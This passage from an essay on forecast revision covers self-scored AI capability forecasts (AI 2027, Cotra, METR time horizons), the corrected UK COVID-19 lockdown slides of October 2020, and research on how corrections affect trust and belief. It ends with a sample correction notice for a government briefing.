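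### Scoring a forecast in public

A forecaster can also pre-empt critics by publicly scoring their own forecast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% as more data came in. The score depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%, while a plain average of all the predictions gives 75% and their median gives 84%. They chose the less flattering method and published the other results too. Ideally, a forecaster would choose the scoring rule before the results are in.

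Ajeya Cotra's review of her own forecast is unusually specific about what went wrong. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the leading time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. On 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

Her footnotes trace the forecast to a rule of thumb, two doublings a year, which she had applied to a starting figure of five hours. She shows what other periods would have given:

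| Period used for the growth rate | Doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She had known about the faster recent pace and raised her estimate slightly, from 20 hours to 24, but had not done the calculation. She had also counted from the start of January instead of from Opus 4.5's release in November, which left out more than a month of growth. Few writers mention the correction when they reuse a corrected figure, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says that METR first gave Opus 4.6 about 14.5 hours and then corrected this to 12, so anyone who remembered the old number could see why hers was different.

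The review is less convincing as a judgment on the January forecast. Nobody could score a forecast for December in March, and her main evidence was one model's result, which had a very wide interval. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of about a working week, if that means 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess. She may have overcorrected, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect four in ten results to fall outside a 60% range, so one surprising result is a weak reason to discard a forecast.

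### The slides of 31 October 2020

When the UK government announced a second COVID-19 lockdown for England on 31 October 2020, Patrick Vallance presented charts of projected hospital admissions and deaths. On one chart, the top of the range reached about 1,500 deaths a day by early December. The government later found an error and reissued the slides with the top of the range at about 1,000. The first wave had peaked at roughly that level, so only the original chart suggested that the second wave could soon be much worse. Newspapers reported the change after MPs voted for the lockdown on 4 November.

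Another slide had a different problem. It showed winter scenarios from several research groups, one of which rose to about 4,000 deaths a day. That scenario was several weeks old, and critics noticed that it implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the real number was below 300. The government had presented a scenario that newer data had already contradicted, but nobody had made an arithmetical mistake. In the public argument, people soon confused this problem with the one on the other slide.

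The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, responded on 5 November. Its main criticism was that the government had used figures in public without promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind them. It warned that this could confuse people and undermine confidence in the numbers. Publishing the data with the slides might also have exposed the error sooner, perhaps before the vote.

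The original chart appeared on live television, but the correction went into a file on a government website, so most people who saw the original number probably never saw the corrected one.

### Do changes cost trust?

Forecasters sometimes hold back a revision because they fear it will make them look unreliable. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested this in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. Participants decided whether to close schools based on snow forecasts, some of which changed as the day approached. Inconsistent forecasts lowered trust somewhat, but inaccurate ones lowered it more. A forecaster who keeps an old number to look consistent therefore risks losing more trust than a revision would.

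In a 2023 follow-up, Burgeno and Joslyn found that inconsistency slightly raised trust. They suggest that the change alerted people to the uncertainty and made them more cautious. Because the two results conflict, the safest reading is that a changed forecast does little harm by itself. Giving a probability as well as a single number also reduced the damage from inaccurate forecasts. But a snow forecast can be checked within a day or two, while a reader of an AI forecast may wait years to learn whether a revision improved it.

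*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies in the short term. That gain could shrink when the projections later changed, and trust in science could even fall. Stressing the uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts. But the harm from playing it down comes later, when projections change, so a forecaster who expects to publish revisions for years has more to lose from overconfidence at the start.

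### Why old numbers persist

A correction can also fail because people keep using the old information. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did this less when the reports included evidence of another cause, such as arson.

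Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found that corrections did not completely remove the effect of the original information, though the remaining effect was small on average. Most of the studies were about stories or news claims. A forecast number might be easier to correct, because the correction supplies a new number, or harder, because people copy numbers into other documents.

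The warehouse experiment suggests that a correction should give the cause as well as the new value. An official who reads only that a time horizon has fallen from 14.5 hours to 12 is most likely to assume that the AI did worse than people thought. Adding the sentence "The test results have not changed" rules out that explanation.

### A correction notice

Suppose an agency used METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 in a briefing on 24 February 2026, and extended the trend since GPT-4 to a working month of 167 hours. From 14.5 hours, that takes 3.5 doublings of 133 days, which ends in May 2027. From 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings of 138 days, which ends in July. The notice could read:

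> **Correction, 4 March 2026**
>
> Our briefing of 24 February said that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 14.5 hours. The correct figure is 12 hours. METR, which runs the tests, found a mistake in its calculation, but the test results have not changed. Progress now looks slightly slower. Task length has doubled about every 138 days since 2023, not every 133. If that pace continues, task length will reach a working month in July 2027, not May. The uncertainty in the 12-hour figure (5 to 66 hours) is much larger than this change, so plans that allow for that uncertainty can stay as they are. We recommend reviewing any decision that depends on the May date.

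Because of the last paragraph, readers don't have to work out for themselves whether the change matters, and critics can't present a two-month shift as a failure of the forecast. If the change had come from new tasks, the writer would begin the notice with "Revision" and say that the old figure was the best available at the time.

The agency should put the notice at the top of the briefing and on the chart itself, with the old value still visible, so that anyone with an old copy can recognise it. It should also send the notice to everyone who received the original, including any reporter who quoted it. If a minister has used the figure in Parliament, the minister's office needs the notice first, because the minister may have to correct the record there.
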